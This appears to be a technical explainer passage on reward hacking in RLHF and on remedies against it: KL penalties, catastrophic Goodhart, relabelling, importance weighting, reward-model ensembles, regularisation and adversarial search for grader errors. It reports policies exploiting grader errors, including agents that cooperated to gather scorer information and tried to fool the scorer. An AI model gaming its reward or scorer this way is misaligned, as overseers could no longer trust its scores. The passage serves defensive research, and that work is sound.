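A KL penalty also offers less protection when the policy is more capable. Suppose developers have corrected the flattering summary's score and train the weaker policy with β = 0.01. If the gibberish has a base probability of 10⁻³⁰, it still makes up a negligible share of the optimal policy's outputs. If the gibberish has a base probability of 10⁻⁵ and the policy can find it by searching, that share is about 69%. Training can also reach this optimum, because the policy will sample the gibberish and receive the high score.

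A policy that can run programs also needs something to guide its search. The search by Kwa and colleagues used the reward model's internal calculations. A policy has little to guide it if it can't obtain the grader or a close copy and gets no score until it submits its final answer. Scores would help only if near misses scored higher than other text. A policy making 10,000 blind guesses per attempt would still have about one chance in 10²⁶ of finding the gibberish.

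Agents may be able to overcome some of these obstacles together. METR found that some of the agents in July risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others. An agent working alone would have got this information too late to use it. Even so, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR studied, and they spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

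The commenter on Turner's essay assumed that nobody would come across the brainwashing lights without an artificial search. That assumption weakens once the systems in training can run such searches themselves. An agent that could show viewers thousands of light patterns, measure their reactions and keep adjusting the most effective ones could arrive at the brainwashing sequence by ordinary trial and error.

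## Keeping the grader correct as more outputs come within reach

Developers can limit how far the policy changes, label its current outputs, make the grader score unfamiliar outputs conservatively, or look for the grader's errors before the policy reaches them. These remedies fail under different conditions, so it makes sense to combine them and to know how to recognize each failure.

### Limiting samples and divergence

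The easiest remedy is to search less, by drawing fewer samples, stopping the run earlier or raising the KL penalty. The table shows how the number of samples affects the result in the summary example when best-of-N returns the highest-scoring summary.

| N | Share of flattering summaries | Grader's average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
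| 40 | 4% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.46 |

True reward peaks at around 40 samples, and with 1,000 the selected summaries are worse than a single random one. As with a weaker KL penalty, the grader's score keeps rising past the peak, so a separate judge has to grade a few outputs at each setting. If the judge's average score diverges from the grader's, the remedy is failing. The remedy needs few labels, but it also holds back rare good outputs, such as the excellent summary in an unfamiliar format.

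A KL penalty also relies on an assumption about how large the grader's errors can get. Kwa and colleagues treat the score as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly extreme scores become rare under the base policy. Scores are heavy-tailed if extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential decay, meaning that for every positive a, e^(ax) · P(score > x) grows without limit as x grows.

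Suppose a new policy copies the base policy, except that it produces outputs scoring above a threshold t with probability 10/t. Those outputs contribute at least 10 to its average score. The table gives the new policy's KL divergence from the base policy, first when the base policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail), and then when it exceeds t with probability e^−t (a light tail).

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
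|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite average, a policy can keep a high average score while its divergence from the base policy shrinks towards zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy can't have gained much of it, so nearly all of the extra score is error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. A developer watching only the divergence would miss the problem. The policy behaves as before in almost every sample, so a better warning sign is an average score that rises while the median stays the same.

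The theorem describes policies that the penalty permits, but training may not be able to find them. In the last row, the base policy exceeds the threshold once in 10¹⁸ samples, so no realistic run would produce such an output. In the middle row, it exceeds the threshold once in a billion samples. A very large run might produce such an output, and a single sample with a score of 1,000 could then dominate an update. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think it more likely that divergence and reward would both grow large.

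They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. The result can fail if the error depends on the true reward. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward but is large for mediocre outputs and absent for all others. As the required score rises, the outputs that pass come almost entirely from the mediocre range.

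To see which case applies in practice, they scored 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat with the Starling reward model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, which would make them light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, and samples of this size provide little information about the extreme tail. Developers can rule out the catastrophic case by limiting scores to a fixed range, but this can introduce a different error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. A fixed range also doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking. In the summary example, scores never exceed 1, but flattering summaries still make up 60% of the penalised optimum at β = 0.02.

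### Labelling what the policy now writes

The most direct way to extend the grader's data is to label fresh outputs from the current policy and retrain the grader on them. This works well for outputs the grader overestimates, because training the policy makes them common. About one in a thousand random summaries from the base policy is flattering, compared with about 120 in 200 from the optimal policy at β = 0.02.

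*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of this kind, using a reward model in place of human judgement. The gap between the grader and the true reward shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and the gap never closed. Restarting from the base policy in each round was the most robust approach, probably because a policy that continues from the previous round keeps behaviour it learned from the old grader's mistakes. However, restarting left less room for optimization. Each round requires new labels and delays training. If the gap on fresh outputs is no smaller than in the previous round, more labels of the same kind probably won't help.

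Developers who can't afford new labels can reweight the old ones. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (July 2025), Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama retrain the reward model during the run, multiplying each comparison's contribution by an importance weight:

w = [π(y₁) · π(y₂)] / [π₁(y₁) · π₁(y₂)]

Here π is the current policy and π₁ is the policy that wrote the two labelled outputs. Averaged over many comparisons, the weighted data behave as if π had written them, so the method needs π₁'s probability for every labelled output.

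The formula also requires π₁ to give every output a positive probability. The softmax function guarantees this in theory, but weighting can't help with an output that is missing from the data. A few examples can also carry most of the weight, which is commonly measured by the effective number of labels, (Σw)² / Σw². For example, if a thousand labelled summaries from the base policy include 899 adequate ones, 100 excellent ones and one flattering one, and each is weighted by its own probability ratio, the effective number of labels is about 130 for the optimum at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02 it is about three, because the flattering summary has most of the total weight.

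To avoid such extremes, the researchers replaced π₁ in the denominator with a mixture of 90% π₁ and 10% π, then raised the weight to the power of 0.001. They retrained the reward model every 100,000 training samples. A larger reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the results. The table shows how often this larger model preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer.

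| Task | Model | Before reinforcement learning | Standard training | Three corrected stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

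The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The gains were large for summaries but only about three points for chat. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, a Pythia 1B model improved from 57.0% to 70.4%. Two more stages raised another Pythia 1B run from 71.7% to 74.9%, though the last stage added little. Retraining the reward model twice lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

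The weights' contribution is less clear. After each stage, the method also resets the reference policy for the KL penalty to the current policy. In single runs, standard training reached 59.6%, resetting the reference while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further, although weakening the penalty alone didn't match the full method. The weights were also nearly equal. With these settings, no comparison can get a weight above about 1.002, and one that is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the current policy still gets about 0.9.

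### Grading cautiously where data are thin

A third remedy lowers the scores of outputs that the grader is unsure about, without changing the labels. The usual method is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training data, and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine them. Suppose three models score a flattering summary at 3.0, 0.2 and 0.2, on a scale with no upper limit, and all three score an excellent summary at 0.9.

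- The mean gives the flattering summary 1.13, so one bad model is enough to put it ahead.
- The minimum gives it 0.2. This prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward.
- The mean minus a multiple of the variance gives it about 0.26 if the multiple is 0.5. Like a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, this rule penalises outputs on which the models disagree.

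Using an ensemble of reward functions can help when a new policy reaches situations that the old one did not. In a small simulated environment, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) trained new policies from scratch on reward functions learned alongside an earlier policy. With a single learned reward function, some of the new policies did much better than the earlier one, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost nothing. With five-member ensembles, every new policy did at least as well as the earlier one across 20 runs. The ensembles made no difference to the earlier policies, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no benefit.

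Cautious scoring can also penalize good outputs. If the three models scored the excellent summary in the unfamiliar format at 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, taking the minimum would give it 0.3, and the policy would never learn to write it. Disagreement also predicts quality poorly among ordinary outputs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured a correlation of only −0.05 between two models' disagreement and the true reward on a policy's usual responses, compared with −0.70 on responses designed to exploit one of the models. A penalty on disagreement therefore mostly adds noise until the policy produces very unfamiliar outputs.

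Ensembles also take extra memory and computing power. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both and that developers could add to an already trained reward model.

None of these rules helps when every member makes the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the reward models shared some errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards generalised better than those whose members differed only in the final training on preferences. If five models each had an independent 20% chance of overrating a long summary, all five would overrate it in only about one in 3,000 cases. But if they all learned from the same comparisons, in which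 longer summaries usually won, they might all overrate it, and the minimum would be as wrong as any single score. Low disagreement is therefore not a sign of safety, and shared errors can be found only by independently checking outputs that all the models score highly.

Hidden-state regularisation tries to make a single reward model generalise better. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with a new one that outputs a score. Training this randomly initialised layer can distort the language model's internal representations, known as its hidden states, and with them its ability to handle unfamiliar text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original layer alongside the new one and train both, minimising

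(1 − α) · (preference loss) + α · (text-generation loss)

In the simplest and most stable version, the second term rewards the model for still being able to generate the preferred answers. The table compares this version with an ordinary reward model and the best ensemble of three, all built on a 2-billion-parameter model. Only the first of the three test sets resembles the training data.

| Test set | Training examples | Ordinary | Ensemble | Regularised |
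|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 400,000 | 72.1% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| HHH-Alignment | 400,000 | 73.4% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| MT-Bench | 400,000 | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| Unified-Feedback | 40,000 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| HHH-Alignment | 40,000 | 70.3% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| MT-Bench | 40,000 | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.0% |

Regularisation needs no extra data and only one reward model, and it helped most on HHH-Alignment. The regularised model still misranked at least one in five unfamiliar comparisons. These figures count every wrong ranking equally, whether or not it would affect training. Unlike an ensemble, the method gives developers no measure of the grader's uncertainty about each output.

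### Searching ahead of the policy

Developers can also train a second policy to find the grader's errors. Bukharin and colleagues start this attacker from an ordinary chat model and pay it

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) exceeds the chat model's average score on the prompt

R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is another reward model, and λ is around 10. If R₁ falls below the threshold, the attacker receives a much lower reward. It therefore learns to write responses that R₁ scores highly and R₂ scores very low. The researchers keep the responses with unusually high disagreement and pair each with an ordinary good response to the same prompt. They then add the pairs to the training data, with the ordinary response automatically labeled as better.

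The attacker found different errors in different reward models. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third, with 340 billion parameters, to responses without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attack had succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

In tests on real preference data, policies trained with the repaired grader kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary grader. The repair mainly delayed reward hacking and barely raised the best true reward that a policy reached in the simulated setting. The repaired grader's accuracy on the standard benchmark RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so most of the benefit would not have shown up in an ordinary accuracy test. The two rounds of attacks and repairs tripled the total computing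 time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding about 1,000 pairs worked best, and adding more made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar. The method also cannot detect errors that both reward models make.

An ordinary policy may not be able to reach these outputs. The attacker starts from the same chat model as the policy, but it trains for a different reward and can end up producing very different outputs. In a simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times as long as was best for it, then counted the responses that were actually very bad but that the grader scored above average. These made up only 1.3% of the policy's responses to test prompts, compared with all of the attacker's. The policy's errors were mostly milder, such as excessive formatting. Even so, the repaired grader made ordinary training more stable, so the attacker's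 examples probably had something in common with errors that the policy could reach.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, stay closer to plausible text. To find bad responses with high scores, they build a response one token at a time from the k tokens that a model considers most likely, choosing the one that maximises

r(text so far) + α · log π(token)

The repair uses variants of only 5% of the grader's training pairs, the ones it already ranks most confidently. On average, the repaired graders were harder to mislead with padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings. A similar search can find good responses that get low scores. Random edits and prompts to another model mostly failed to find these, so the search is one of the few methods here that could discover the underrated format.

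These responses read naturally, but the policy may still be unable to reach them. The researchers deliberately misaligned the model that proposes the bad responses by training it on reversed preferences. Even a text made of likely tokens can be unlikely as a whole, because the token probabilities multiply.

When developers find an output that the grader scores too high, they can first compute its probability under the policy they are training and compare that with the probabilities of texts of the same length that the policy writes. They should then identify the feature that earns the high score, such as missing punctuation, and count how often it appears in ordinary samples. Finally, they should score partial versions, such as texts with only some of the punctuation missing. A policy that independently omits each of 20 punctuation marks with probability 1/100 would omit them all only once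 in 10⁴⁰ attempts, but the error is still worth fixing if the score rises with every missing mark.

### Spending 1,000 labels

In the summary example, suppose the developers have 1,000 labels and plan to train with β = 0.02. They want to rank each kind of output by its probability under the trained policy multiplied by its overestimate. They can estimate the probability without training the policy or using any labels. They draw a million summaries from the base policy, group similar ones, and weight each summary by exp(score/β), as in the formula for the penalised optimum.

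The second factor takes some labels. The developers spend 50 each on the adequate, excellent and flattering summaries, and label all ten in the unfamiliar format, which uses 160. (The table also includes the two kinds that the sample would miss.)

| Summary | Share at β = 0.02 | Overestimate | Product | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adequate | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2. Excellent | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
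| 3. Long and flattering | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 490 |
| 4. Excellent, unfamiliar format | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | None (0.7 too low) | 0 | 10 |
| 5. High-scoring gibberish | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.0 | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0 |
| 6. Expert-written | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh outputs after retraining | | | | 400 |

Only the flattering summary has a product worth acting on, so it gets another 440 labels. The remaining 400 labels go to the retrained policy's outputs, in two later rounds of 200.

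The ranking also shows when to stop labeling an output. If retraining lowers the flattering summary's score only to 0.6, its share at the optimum still falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so labeling it further would be a waste.

If a kind of output never appeared in a million samples, its probability is at most about three in a million, with 95% confidence. If that kind has the top score of 1.0, then once the developers have corrected the flattering summary's score, the odds of the unseen kind against an excellent summary at the optimum are at most 0.00003 · exp(0.1/β). This limits the unseen kind to about 0.4% of outputs in the first training run, where β = 0.02, but it could make up 40% in the second, where β = 0.01. A million samples are therefore a good preview of only the first run.

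Ranking by overestimates gives the unfamiliar format a product of zero, which is reasonable for this run because correcting its grade would make almost no difference. Developers who plan to move to a stronger policy or a much weaker penalty should also set aside some labels for underestimates.

### When to repeat the assessment

An assessment is valid only for the policy and settings that produced the samples. Developers should repeat it before continuing a run whenever one of these things happens:

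1. They change the base model, the prompts, the tools or the examples that the policy learns from.
2. They raise the temperature or the number of samples, weaken the KL penalty, reset its reference policy, or start rewarding novelty or partial progress.
3. The effective number of labels for the current policy falls below a minimum that they chose in advance, such as 100.
4. The grader's average score rises while the median or an independent check does not.
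5. A search finds a high-scoring bad output that the policy could reach directly or through partial versions.

They should also repeat the check at fixed intervals, since a policy can change without triggering any of these conditions. Each time, they draw new samples at the training settings, recompute the ranking, and have a judge other than the grader evaluate 200 random outputs. A sample of 200 has at least a 95% chance of including any given kind of output that makes up 1.5% or more of what the policy writes. If the check finds a serious overestimate, they should return to the last version of the policy that passed, repair the grader, and resume training from there.
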